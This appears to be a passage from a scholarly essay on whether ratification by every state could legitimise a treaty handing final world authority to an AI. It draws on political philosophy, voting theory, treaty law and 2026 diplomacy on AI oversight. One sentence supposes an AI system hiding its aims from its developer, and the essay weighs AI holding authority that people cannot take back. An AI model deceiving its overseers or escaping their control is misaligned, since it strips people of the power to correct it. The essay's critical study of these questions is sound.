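Philip Pettit, a republican theorist whose view of domination Bales drew on, also applies the idea to states. *The Globalized Republican Ideal* (Pettit 2016) describes a world in which states do not dominate their own people and no people is dominated by another state, a multinational corporation or an international agency. An earlier chapter by Pettit, *Legitimate International Institutions*, argues that international agencies can dominate the states they regulate, just as states can dominate individuals, and that democratic control helps make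 a state's power legitimate.

If the parallel holds, states need continuing control over any agency they create, and their initial agreement to create it does not give them that control. The AI named in the handover treaty would be the most powerful international agency ever set up, and under Article 2 the states that created it could not recall it by withdrawing. Pettit's theory is the least favourable to the treaty of all the theories that give states a role, because on his account peoples could come under domination by agreeing to it.

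### Authority earned by results

Raz's own account of authority does not require consent. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, sets out its two conditions. The first is that people would act better on the reasons they already have by following the authority's directives than by not following them. The second is that acting on the right reasons matters more in the case at hand than deciding for oneself. A harbour pilot meets both conditions. The captain already has every reason to avoid the rocks, the pilot knows where they are, and avoiding them matters more than the captain's independence. Choosing a spouse fails the second condition, even if a matchmaking agency would choose better.

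This is probably the most promising theory for someone who wants an AI to rule, but it makes the treaty nearly irrelevant. An AI would have authority only if it met both conditions, and meeting them would be enough whether or not any state had ratified. The conditions also apply separately to each subject and each state, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. An AI might therefore have authority over vaccine distribution but not over family law, whereas Article 1 hands over final authority on everything at once.

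Consent could still help indirectly. An authority can solve coordination problems only if people follow it, and Besson thinks consent strengthens respect for international law in practice. Universal ratification might therefore help an AI meet Raz's first condition, but it could not replace that condition.

Superior knowledge would not be enough either. The philosopher John Tasioulas doubts that it entitles anyone to direct others, because an expert gives people reasons to believe something, not a duty to obey. Those under an authority also need some way to tell whether it meets Raz's conditions. Lefkowitz notes that an equal vote gives citizens of a democracy some reason to think that a law they dislike was an honest attempt to serve everyone. Lefkowitz believes that some international institutions that are neither democratic nor the product of fair agreement can also pass this test. An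 AI that had never governed would have no record for people to judge, and if it ruled badly, they would find out after they had lost the power to replace it.

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), by Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane, sets a standard that combines consent with results. Democratic states must keep consenting to an institution, and the institution must respect basic human rights, bring benefits that states could not get without it, and live up to its own declared aims and procedures. It must also be open enough for outsiders to check all this and to contest the terms on which it operates. The handover treaty would fail the consent test as soon as it entered into force, because states could no longer withdraw their consent, even if they still approved of the AI.

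### Four ways to fall short

Van Rooyen discusses four reasons why a state's consent might fail to make a treaty legitimate. It might be involuntary, uninformed, unauthorised or immoral.

A government that ratifies a treaty under threat of force, or without understanding the text, has not really consented. This invalidates that government's consent, but it is no objection to a theory that requires real consent. Van Rooyen also thinks these faults are less serious in practice than critics suppose. They would have an unusually large effect on the handover treaty, though, because it depends on every ratification, and a single invalid consent would defeat the claim that all states had agreed. A government that joined the Montreal Protocol under pressure might have a complaint, but the protocol would continue without it.

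Lack of authorisation is the only one of the four that van Rooyen counts against the theory itself. A state can consent freely, with full information, and still have no right to speak for its people. This objection would apply to every undemocratic government. If supporters of the handover replied that only the democracies' consent matters, they would give up the claim that everyone agreed, and people living under dictatorships would be bound without any say.

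Consent can be immoral in two ways. The first is that states sometimes agree to something that harms outsiders. Van Rooyen's example is the European Union's customs union, which critics blame for holding back African economies. The remedy is to get the outsiders' consent as well, so the fault lies in how states apply the theory. The handover treaty would handle this problem better than almost any ordinary treaty, because every state would be a party to it.

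The other form of the objection is that some agreements are wrong even when everyone they harm has agreed, such as a state's consent to the genocide of its own population. Van Rooyen answers that anyone would doubt whether such consent was genuine, and that the officials who gave it would be harming other people. The fault would again be that the consent was invalid or unauthorised. That seems right about genocide, where the harm is obvious. The case of a handover to AI is less clear, since informed people might sincerely want it and life under the AI might be comfortable. The complaint would then be that the governments gave away something that was not theirs to give. This is also a complaint about authorisation, and it would apply even to an elected government if its voters had never meant to grant it so much power.

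### When one state refuses

If the consent of every state is necessary, a single government could stop a handover that all the others wanted. Many philosophers find this hard to accept even for ordinary treaties. The main objection, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that it is unclear why a rule's authority should depend on the agreement of governments, many of which lack the consent of their own people, when the rule could prevent wars or slow climate change if all states complied.

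Christiano proposes a compromise in which a state may refuse a treaty that serves a morally required aim, but only if it gives an acceptable reason and proposes a workable alternative. It may not reject what nearly all well-informed scientists believe, leave the burden to others, or wreck a solution that works only if everyone adopts it, as a group of drivers would by insisting on their own rules of the road. The reason may be wrong, as long as reasonable people can disagree about it.

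A government that rejected the handover treaty would easily pass this test. It could say that it doubts the AI will behave as its designers expect, and propose that humans keep governing with AI as an adviser. Besson would count the refusal only if the state was democratic, because the exception exists to protect citizens' equal voice. On that view, requiring unanimity among all states is stricter than morality requires, since the vetoes of undemocratic states would not count.

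Lefkowitz asks whether states owe it to each other to accept common rules at all. Kant argued that people who cannot avoid dealing with one another must submit to a common legal order. Lefkowitz argues that people who can treat each other justly by limiting their dealings have no such duty and may choose whether to join. He thinks states today are mostly in this position. The common rules they must accept are largely those that keep them from harming each other, such as the bans on aggressive war and on intervention in other countries' affairs, and the rules on cross-border pollution.

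An uncontrollable AI built in one country would endanger all the others. That danger is an argument for binding states to a treaty that prohibits building one, as another rule against harming their neighbours, but it doesn't show that any state has a duty to accept an AI as its ruler. For an authorising treaty like the handover treaty, it is therefore much easier to defend the claim that the consent of every state, or at least every democracy, is necessary than the claim that it is sufficient.

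### A treaty that ends the system of states

Most of this literature is about trade, pollution, human rights and loans. States that make a bad agreement on these subjects survive it and can complain, renegotiate or, in most cases, leave. Christiano keeps states as the building blocks of the international order only "for the time being", partly because the democratic ones have learned to answer to their citizens. He also argues that where nobody knows how to solve a problem, different groups of states can try different solutions. A permanent handover to AI would end the accountability that gives states' consent its weight, and it would commit all states to a single experiment that nobody could stop.

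Christiano's account of fair bargaining supports the same conclusion. People make many agreements in a lifetime, so an unequal position in one may not matter much if they had equal chances overall. In a simpler case he considers, where each person makes only one agreement in a lifetime, fairness requires that everyone have equal access to the knowledge that bears on their interests and an equal opportunity to refuse or leave. The handover treaty comes close to this case for states. It might be their last important bargain, with no later ones to make up for a poor result, and Article 2 removes the chance to leave.

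Besson understands sovereignty as autonomy and rejects the old idea that it is bound up with a state's consent. This means a sovereign state can consent only to agreements that enhance its autonomy. A small country can claim that a trade court gives it more control over its affairs, since the court protects it from larger countries. It is hard to see how any country could claim this about a treaty that takes away its final say over everything. Older doubts about concentrating power also apply. Kant feared in 1795 that a universal monarchy would become a soulless despotism and then collapse into anarchy. Raz also preferred a world of separate states, bound by the rules of international organisations, to a world government.

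Still, states can sometimes agree to their own end, as Tanganyika and Zanzibar did in 1964 when they merged into what became Tanzania. Christiano hopes that in the long run states will become less powerful units within democratic world institutions, and wants the states themselves to create those institutions so that the people who will live under them have some control over the process. If states may found a world federation, a supporter of the handover can ask why they may not appoint an AI instead. The difference is that people whose country joins a democratic federation gain a vote in the new state in return for losing the final say in their old one. Under Article 1 they would lose the final say, and no vote they kept could overrule the AI.

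## What happens when every state has a veto

Article 3 of the handover treaty gives each state a veto, because the treaty cannot take effect if any government declines to ratify it. Besson and Christiano would respect only some refusals, depending on who refuses and why. Economists and political scientists instead ask which voting rule people would choose for a group before they knew which votes they would lose.

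### Two costs of deciding together

The standard model comes from *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), by the economists James Buchanan (not Allen Buchanan, who criticises state consent) and Gordon Tullock. They imagine a group of N members that can act only if K of them agree, and ask how much a typical member can expect to lose at each value of K.

*External costs* are the losses a member suffers when others take a decision that harms them. These costs are highest when any one member can act for the whole group. They fall as K rises and reach zero at unanimity, where each member can block whatever would do them harm. *Decision costs* are the time and effort of reaching agreement. They rise with K, and they rise steeply near the end, because each of the last few members can hold out for better terms. A member's total cost is the sum of the two:

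C(K) = E(K) + D(K)

The best rule sets K where this sum is lowest. Beyond that point, the added difficulty of getting one more member's agreement outweighs the added protection.

How many people should have to agree depends on the decision. Ten people who own a block of flats might let any one of them replace a light bulb, require six votes to repaint the stairs, and require all ten to sell the building. Buchanan and Tullock expected people to demand wider agreement where being outvoted could harm them most, as with decisions that take away basic rights or property. They also gave unanimity a special place in choosing a constitution, because people who don't know which later votes they will win can all accept the same voting rules.

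By this reasoning, a handover to AI calls for near-unanimous consent. An outvoted state would lose its final say over everything and could not win it back in a later vote. The argument about constitutions is less helpful to the treaty's supporters, because it depends on later votes in which losses and gains might even out. It also depends on people not knowing where they will stand, but a government with nuclear weapons or leading AI companies already knows what it would be giving up.

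### The cost of doing nothing

External costs fall to zero at unanimity only if the group's failure to act can't hurt any member. The political philosopher Brian Barry attacked this assumption in *Political Argument* (1965), with the example of five passengers in a railway compartment that has no sign about smoking. Unanimity could mean that nobody smokes until all five agree to allow it, so a single objector can keep the air clean. It could also mean that anyone may smoke until all five agree to stop, which lets a single smoker fill the compartment with smoke. A unanimity rule therefore favours the default but doesn't determine what the default is.

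Defenders of unanimity can reply that the passengers who dislike smoke may pay the smoker to stop. They can, but they would be buying clean air from the person spoiling it. If the default were no smoking, the smoker would have to pay them for permission to smoke.

In a 1969 article, the political scientist Douglas Rae counted both kinds of loss. A member loses when the group does something the member opposed, and also when it rejects something the member wanted. Suppose each of the five passengers is equally likely to favour or oppose a proposal, and decides independently. Each passenger then loses about 47 per cent of the time under unanimity and 31 per cent under simple majority. Rae argued that majority rule is best for someone who minds both kinds of loss equally.

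Few people would consider an unwanted handover and a blocked one equally bad. To estimate roughly how much worse an unwanted handover must be to justify a veto, suppose that 197 of 198 states want the treaty. A state that cannot tell in advance which side it will be on is 197 times as likely to be among the willing. It should want the lone objector to have a veto only if an unwanted handover would be more than 197 times as bad for a state as a blocked one. With ten objectors, the ratio falls to about 19. A permanent loss of authority might be 197 times as bad as a delay, since governments can always reconsider a treaty they have blocked. But someone who expects the AI to cure most diseases would not consider the delay a minor harm.

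### One rule, two treaties

Treaties on AI can have either of the defaults in Barry's compartment. If a treaty authorises an AI to take charge, as the handover treaty does, one state's refusal keeps humans in charge, or at least prevents anyone from claiming that the world agreed to the handover. If a treaty prohibiting superintelligence also needed every state's consent, one refusal would let the race to build it continue.

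Governments have tried something close to the second arrangement. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it. Thirty years later it is still not in force, because several of them, including the United States, China and India, have not ratified it. Most treaties that ban something avoid this delay by taking effect with fewer states, as the Montreal Protocol did.

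The two defaults also differ in how long they last. A government that refuses to ratify the handover treaty can change its mind later, as can its successors, but once the last state ratifies, nobody can reverse the decision. A refusal to ban superintelligence may also be irreversible, because a company might build the system while diplomats are arranging the next round of talks. One can therefore consistently want every state to have a veto over a handover and no state to have one over a ban.

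Supporters of rule by AI will object that human government is not a safe default either. If the risk of nuclear war is 0.5 per cent a year, a ten-year delay carries roughly a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe. This is Barry's objection again, and it is fair. But while the risk is a reason to want the treaty, it is not evidence that the treaty would prevent a nuclear war, and a state could reasonably ask for such evidence before giving up its veto.

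### The odds of 198 ratifications

If each of the 198 parties to the Montreal Protocol independently ratifies a new treaty with probability p, the chance that all of them ratify it is p^198.

| Chance that each party ratifies | Refusals to expect | Chance that all 198 ratify |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9.9 | About 1 in 26,000 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 14% |
| 99.65% | 0.7 | 50% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |

If 198 governments decided independently and each was 99 per cent likely to accept a treaty, at least one would probably reject it. Yet all 198 parties ratified the Montreal Protocol, and few people in 1987 would have put each one's chance of ratifying at even 99.9 per cent. The calculation is too pessimistic largely because it assumes independence. Beron and colleagues found that most countries decided on the protocol without regard to what others did, but their decisions could still be correlated because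 governments that ignore each other can read the same science and apply to the same fund.

If the parties do not decide independently, the 99 per cent figure alone does little to determine the chance that all of them ratify. If they moved together in twenty independent blocs, each 99 per cent likely to ratify, that chance would be 82 per cent instead of 14. Or suppose political conditions are equally likely to be good or bad, and each party's probability of ratifying is 99.99 per cent in good conditions and 98.01 per cent in bad ones. The average is still 99 per cent, but the chance that all ratify is about a half. If all 198 always did the same thing, it would be 99 per cent. It could also be zero, for instance if the treaty always favoured one of two rivals and the other always refused. A treaty on which AI should govern the world might well favour one rival in this way.

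A veto held by one reluctant country is much weaker over a century than it looks in any single year, because the country has to keep refusing but needs to ratify only once. If one last holdout remains, and each year there is a 5 per cent chance that a government that will ratify comes to power, the odds are better than even that the country ratifies within 14 years. Article 2 forbids parties to withdraw. Depositaries have sometimes let a state take back its ratification before a treaty enters into force, but the handover treaty doesn't guarantee this.

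### The most optimistic and the most pessimistic

When any one actor can go ahead alone, by contrast, action becomes more likely as the group grows. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In one of their examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne strain and must decide whether to publish what they know, which might help others prepare a defence or help someone make a weapon. Each scientist means well and honestly estimates whether publishing would do more good than harm. But if each is free to publish, the most optimistic scientist effectively decides for everyone, and the larger the group, the further that scientist's estimate is likely to be from the truth.

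Suppose a handover to AI would be harmful and any one of 198 governments could carry it out alone. If each government has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly thinking the handover beneficial, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is 86 per cent.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should conform more to the judgement of the group. They can pool their evidence before acting, and they can discount their own estimates, as a sensible bidder does at an auction, knowing that the winner is usually the person who overvalued the lot. Failing that, they can defer to a procedure such as a majority vote.

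When every state has a veto, the most pessimistic one decides. If the handover would be beneficial, and each government has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, the chance that at least one blocks it is 86 per cent. Article 3 therefore solves the unilateralist's curse for lawful handovers by going to the opposite extreme. This may be a reasonable trade for a decision that nobody can reverse, but it is a terrible one for a treaty banning superintelligence, because the government most optimistic about superintelligence can block the ban and then build it.

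The protection also depends on governments making different mistakes. If all of them rely on the same faulty advice, 198 ratifications are hardly better evidence than one.

### Holdouts with a price

Buchanan and Tullock's decision costs rise so steeply partly because a member whose consent is needed can demand something in return. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases, required ratification by industrialised countries responsible for at least 55 per cent of their group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. Once the United States had refused to ratify, the others could not reach that figure without Russia. In May 2004 the European Union agreed to support Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and President Putin promised to speed up ratification. Russia ratified the protocol that November, although its text had not changed.

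India, by contrast, blocked the nuclear test ban because it objected to the treaty's terms, not to get more in return for its consent. At the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in August 1996, it objected that the treaty would let the nuclear powers keep their weapons with no deadline for giving them up. Other states took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3, but India has still not signed. Principle wasn't its only motive, since it tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

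One way to tell a government that is selling its signature from one that objects on principle is to offer it money to ratify the same text. The first will accept if the sum is large enough, while the second will ask for a different text or for none at all. The test is imperfect, because a government can disguise a demand for money as principle, and because some demands for money are fair. China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol until it had a fund, because they wanted compensation for the real cost of addressing a problem that industrialised countries had mostly caused.

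A veto should arguably protect both kinds of holdout. If the rules disregarded refusals made for gain, someone would have to identify them, and a judge who favored the handover could dismiss any objection as greed. A state also has some right to decide what to demand in return for what it gives up.

But the price a state can charge for its signature depends on how badly everyone else wants it, not necessarily on what the state's people would lose. The last state to ratify can therefore charge far more than the first. Even so, the sums need not be large. When the Pacific island state of Nauru recognised the breakaway region of Abkhazia in 2009, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Nauru had asked Moscow for $50 million. If supporters of the handover treaty could buy the remaining holdouts' consent at such prices, the vetoes would protect the world only until somebody paid, and the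 last country's people would lose their say over the future in return for a grant to their treasury.

It is probably safer to respect every refusal of the handover treaty and to be suspicious of any ratification that somebody bought. The case for protecting a state that sells its consent is much weaker when the treaty prohibits dangerous AI. A government that demands payment for not building something that could kill its neighbours is closer to an extortionist than to a reluctant partner. How other states may treat such a government is a question about sanctions.

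### Warsaw, Geneva and Geneva again

The most notorious veto was the *liberum veto* of the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth. Any one of the nobles who sat in its parliament, the Sejm, could object and end the session, which also cancelled everything the session had already passed. In 1652, Władysław Siciński became the first to break up a session alone in this way, when he refused to let it run beyond its usual time. Foreign courts soon found that paying one deputy was cheaper than fighting a war. In the thirty-year reign of Augustus III, which ended in 1763, only one Sejm managed to pass any laws. The constitution of May 1791 abolished the veto, but by 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided up the whole country.

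The veto also failed when the Commonwealth most needed it. In 1773 the three powers wanted the Sejm to approve the first partition, which took nearly a third of the country. A single deputy could have stopped an ordinary session, so the powers' allies convened the Sejm as a confederation, a form of assembly in which a majority was enough, while foreign troops occupied Warsaw. The deputy Tadeusz Rejtan is said to have lain down in a doorway to keep the others from proceeding, but they approved the partition. Although the veto had blocked ordinary laws for decades, it didn't protect the country's territory, because people with enough power changed the procedure first. States that wanted a handover could get around Article 3 in the same way if they could replace it with a treaty that needed fewer ratifications.

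The League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations, required unanimity for most decisions. After Japan invaded Manchuria in September 1931, the League's Council voted by 13 to 1 that Japanese troops should withdraw by a fixed date. Japan cast the only vote against, so the resolution had no legal force. In February 1933 the League's Assembly condemned Japan's conduct by 42 votes to 1, under a procedure in which the votes of the disputing states did not count. Japan walked out and kept Manchuria. Its veto had gained it some time, but the other members were unwilling to use force even when Japan could not block a decision.

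Geneva also hosts the talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). The convention works by consensus, so one objection can block a decision, and it has produced no new weapons law in 30 years. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) reports that after 13 years of discussion, more than 100 states wanted a binding treaty, and seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed to negotiate one within a year.

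The five-day conference in November 2026 began with Russia blocking the agenda. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, gives a critic's account of how the majority's text then shrank:

1. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a mandate to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028.
2. By Thursday evening, all the operative parts were in square brackets, the mark of disputed wording, and "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate".
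3. On Friday the draft spoke of a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain.
4. At about two on Saturday morning, the text proposed to negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", without settling whether it would be binding.
5. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

The states adopted this last version shortly before five in the morning. They agreed to develop rules by consensus but left open whether the rules would be legally binding. Russia was the last to object, but CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from big arms producers, including the United States and Russia. According to Løvold, delegates heard that the Russian delegation had no instructions allowing it to accept any negotiations. If so, no argument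 that night could have changed the result.

When every state can veto a ban, negotiations seldom end in open refusal, because the majority prefers a weak agreement to none and cuts phrases until the most reluctant state stops objecting. The states that wanted a ban can still write a treaty among themselves, as others did for landmines in 1997. That option doesn't exist for a treaty authorising a handover to AI, since a smaller group of states could not authorise anything on behalf of those outside it. Supporters of a handover might instead try to win over the last governments with softer wording, and the final text could be so vague that no one could tell what they had authorised.

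### Where governments stood in late 2026

No government has proposed anything like the handover treaty, and several have publicly taken the opposite position. On 21 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly, Finland and Norway launched an appeal with 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. The appeal declares that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control" (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). It calls on companies to accept mandatory testing before they release a model. It also calls on UN members to explore creating an international institution to set standards, make verification possible and convene states when AI systems reach certain capability levels.

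The launch signatories included Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026), an article on the Turkish-language news site Perspektif, reports that France and others had joined by 25 September, bringing the total to 26 countries. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, Italy and Poland were not on the list.

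Any one of the 26 states that signed the appeal could stop the handover treaty by holding to it. But the appeal is not binding, and a later government could drop it. It is also a poor guide to what the remaining 170 or so states think, because a government may be missing from the list for many reasons, including never having been asked.

The American government rejected the idea of international control the same week. President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that international oversight of AI was a "globalist scheme" (Roytburg, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, 2026). At the Security Council the next day, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked governments for safeguards. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or to constrain it with a "new global governance structure" (ABC News, *Tech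 leaders to UN*, 2026).

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, instead accused unnamed powers of seeking "digital hegemony". Fu said that every country should be free to choose its AI technology and warned against cliques that force others to take sides. As a remedy, Fu recommended open-source models, which anyone can download and run.

Both speeches bear on handing authority to an AI, though neither was about that. A government that will not accept an international body to supervise AI would have to reverse itself completely to accept an AI as the final authority over its own territory. And if every country is to choose its own systems, appointing one system to govern all of them would contradict that principle. On these positions, the United States would refuse a strict prohibiting treaty, and both countries would refuse the handover treaty. Under a rule of unanimity, the American refusal of the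 prohibition would leave American companies free to continue, and either country's refusal of the handover would leave governments in charge.

A smaller group issued a more detailed declaration on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands) and was open to others. The Government of the Netherlands published a version a day later, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies as signatories: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The list includes neither Google nor any Chinese developer.

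The signatories promised to work towards common methods of evaluating the most advanced models, to share information about serious incidents, and to give whistleblowers confidential channels. The companies that develop such models also promised mechanisms to shut them down, even during training and internal use. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks means of enforcement. The promise of a shutdown mechanism is still hard to reconcile with Article 1, since an AI that a company could switch off would not have final authority over anything.

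## Whether the consent is free and informed

A government may ratify a treaty because someone persuaded it, or because someone deceived, bribed or frightened it, and the instrument of ratification looks the same in every case. Van Rooyen's list of defects included involuntary and uninformed consent, and treaty law has its own, narrower tests for both.

### Error, fraud, corruption and force

The United Nations' Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties deals with defective consent in five articles.

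| Article | What went wrong | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | The state was mistaken about a fact that was an essential basis of its consent | The state may invoke the error to invalidate its consent |
| 49 | Another negotiating state deceived it | The state may invoke the fraud |
| 50 | Another negotiating state corrupted its representative, directly or indirectly | The state may invoke the corruption |
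| 51 | Someone coerced its representative through acts or threats against that person | The consent has no legal effect |
| 52 | Someone procured the treaty by threatening or using force, in violation of the principles of the UN Charter | The treaty is void |

A state cannot plead error if its own conduct contributed to the mistake, or if the circumstances should have alerted it to a possible error.

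The rules on fraud and corruption apply only when another negotiating state is responsible. They would not cover a company that hid bad test results from every government, or an AI system that hid its aims from the company. Unless some government was behind the deception, the states that had ratified the handover treaty could plead only error. By the time they did, Article 1 would have given the system final authority, presumably including over their complaint.

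Article 52 covers force but not economic pressure. At the conference that drew up the convention, 19 Asian, African and Latin American states proposed an amendment to invalidate treaties obtained through economic or political pressure. It failed because it would have left very few valid treaties, according to the international lawyer Jan Klabbers, whom Van Rooyen cites. The conference instead adopted a separate declaration, reproduced in the UN General Assembly's *Declaration and Resolutions Adopted by the United Nations Conference* (1969). In it, the conference "solemnly condemns" military, political or economic pressure to make a state conclude a treaty, and asks governments to publicise the condemnation. The declaration attaches no legal consequence to such pressure.

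So a treaty can be valid even if one party signed it under threat of ruin. Courts and governments need to know which treaties are in force, and nearly every negotiation involves some pressure, so a rule against pressure in general would put most treaties in doubt. That is a decent practical reason to treat such a treaty as valid, but it doesn't make the threatened government's consent any freer.

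Even force did not always invalidate a treaty. In 1919 the Allies drafted the Treaty of Versailles without consulting Germany, which then had to sign or face invasion. Lawyers still treat the treaty as valid because the modern ban on force does not apply retroactively. Van Rooyen argues that the treaty was not legitimate in relation to Germany, though Germany may have had a moral duty to respect terms that were justified on other grounds. A supporter of the handover treaty could likewise argue that a state forced to ratify it may have a moral duty to respect its terms, but would then need to defend the handover on its merits rather than on that state's agreement.

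### When refusing becomes worse

Powerful states can also get a signature without threatening anyone. In *Power Politics and the Free Trade Bandwagon*, the political scientist Lloyd Gruber argues that many developing countries joined free-trade agreements because they did not want to be left behind while their neighbours went ahead. The usual explanation is that every country expected to gain.

Suppose a weak country rates its present situation at 10. Two strong countries then make an agreement that diverts trade and investment away from it, and its situation falls to 4. Joining them would raise it to 7, so it joins, but it is still worse off than before anyone proposed the agreement. The strong countries don't have to bluff, because they gain from the agreement whether or not the weak country joins. Gruber calls this "go-it-alone power" in *Ruling the World* (2000). One of the main cases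 is NAFTA, the trade agreement between Mexico, the United States and Canada. The United States and Canada had already signed their own agreement in 1988, so Mexico could no longer choose a North America without one.

In *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, a review of Gruber's book, Rosecrance credits Gruber with new insight into why states join institutions that the balance of power should lead them to resist, but disagrees about why such institutions have multiplied. Gruber's theory is also hard to test, because a government that joined reluctantly will seldom tell its voters so, and the old status quo no longer exists for comparison.

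Whether such consent is voluntary depends on how "voluntary" is defined. Van Rooyen compares two people with no good options, one who hands over a wallet at gunpoint and one who takes a job to avoid starving. The philosopher Serena Olsaretti holds that neither acts voluntarily, because neither has an acceptable alternative. Robert Nozick holds that the worker does, because the employer acted within their rights and did not cause the hunger. Van Rooyen sides with Nozick. On that view, Mexico's consent was voluntary because its neighbours were entitled to trade with each other.

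The same test gives a different result for superintelligence. Consider a country with no AI industry that learns that a foreign company is close to building it. Its government would prefer that nobody build the system. Its second choice would be a treaty that gave it some influence over the design, and its last choice would be for the company to go ahead without one. If the government ratifies the treaty, its signature shows only that it preferred the treaty to being excluded. If 197 of 198 governments reasoned this way, all 198 could ratify even though nearly all of them wanted the system never to exist. And if building something uncontrollable wrongs the neighbours it endangers, the builder had no right to create the choice they faced, and even Nozick would have to count their consent as involuntary.

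Article 3 does not solve this, because the company may still build the system even if a refusal blocks the treaty. Ratification would be good evidence that governments want a handover only if an effective ban on building such systems were already in place, so that refusing would leave things as they are.

### Good standing

One detailed plan for an international AI project relies partly on countries' fear of being excluded. The philosopher William MacAskill set it out in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, a tentative note published by Forethought in January 2026. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The United States and eight allies would found the project, which would eventually build superintelligence, and other countries could buy a stake. The founding governments would hold kill switches for the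 data centres, so this is not a handover treaty.

Countries that stay out fall into two groups. A country is in good standing if it has verifiably not tried to train AI models above a set size without the project's permission, and has not attacked members by cyber or other means. It may buy access to some of the project's models and trade in AI products. It also receives a share of the equity and a promise that nobody will use AI to violate its sovereignty. A country not in good standing gets none of this and is cut out of all AI-related trade. MacAskill argues for joining on the grounds that countries with no part in the project would have little control over AGI, which "at worst" risks "total disempowerment". He admits that limiting the founders to a small group is unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as possibly the only feasible way to get any meaningful international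 control.

The trade exclusion resembles the Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with outsiders, which also exempted outsiders that followed its rules. The exclusion is easier to defend because it punishes dangerous conduct more than refusal to sign. The promise about sovereignty is harder to defend as a reward. The UN Charter already forbids states to attack one another, so requiring a country to earn that promise makes the offer partly a threat.

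The plan also considers using threats to bring the United States into the project. Allies could refuse to supply chips or the machines that make them, or threaten to supply China instead. MacAskill adds that some countries could threaten cyberattacks, strikes on data centres or even war if the United States pursued AGI alone. If an unlawful threat of strikes secured American agreement, the treaty would be void under Article 52, but it would stand if the agreement came from a threat to withhold chips, which could be just as effective.

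A different problem is whether the equity compensates countries for a loss or pays them to cooperate. Compensation should depend on how much a country loses and should be paid even if the country rejects the treaty, whereas a payment for signing goes only to countries that sign. The Montreal Protocol's fund was close to compensation because it covered the extra cost of complying, which countries outside the treaty did not have. With AI, people might lose their work or their political influence whether or not their government signed, so paying only the signatories would leave much of the loss uncompensated.

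To its credit, MacAskill's plan gives equity even to countries that never join, but the amount each country gets has little to do with what it stands to lose. The plan sets aside a tenth of the total equity for countries in good standing, half split equally among them and half by population. If the project were worth $10 trillion and 193 countries qualified, each equal share would be about $2.6 billion, which is more than $200,000 per person in Nauru and less than $2 per person in India. The half split by population would come to about $60 per person everywhere. People in the smallest states would therefore get far more than people elsewhere, though there is no reason to think they have that much more to lose.

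The law also does little to stop governments from selling their consent. If a negotiating state secretly pays a minister $50 million to bring about ratification, the minister's country may invoke Article 50 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties to invalidate its consent, but if the state openly pays the same sum to the national treasury, the ratification is valid.

### The shipping vote

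A dispute over ship emissions shows how hard it is to tell pressure from persuasion. In April 2025 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, approved a draft combining a fuel standard with a charge on greenhouse gases. The vote was 63 to 16 with 24 abstentions, and the United States walked out, according to The Guardian's *Trump threatens vulnerable countries before key shipping emissions vote*. Adoption was due that October.

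A week before the final vote, three American cabinet secretaries said they were considering retaliation if the framework passed. The measures included sanctions, higher port fees and the exclusion of ships from American ports, according to S&P Global. Officials also described threats against individual negotiators. In *US accused of threatening EU diplomats in bid to kill shipping rules* (Mathiesen, Gavin and colleagues, 2025), one European official said that American officials had summoned people to the embassy in London and threatened to have relatives' visas withdrawn. There were eight sources for these accounts, all anonymous. The Guardian understood that Saudi Arabia was offering developing countries sweeteners and the prospect of future deals. A White House spokesperson said that it was "radical climate activists" who had been intimidating countries.

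On 17 October, members voted by 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions, to adjourn for a year. Dialogue Earth's *How countries failed to steer shipping to net zero* reports that China, India and Kenya, which had approved the framework in April, supported the delay. At least 14 of the 63 governments that had voted yes in April did not vote against adjournment. That doesn't prove that anyone intimidated them, since a government can want more time for its own reasons. But Argus' *IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing* (2025) reports that some delegates said "outside pressures" mattered more than the text. AFP's *UN regulator says shipping still wants to decarbonize* (2025) quotes the IMO's Secretary-General, Arsenio Dominguez, as saying that there had not been a meeting like it in 28 years.

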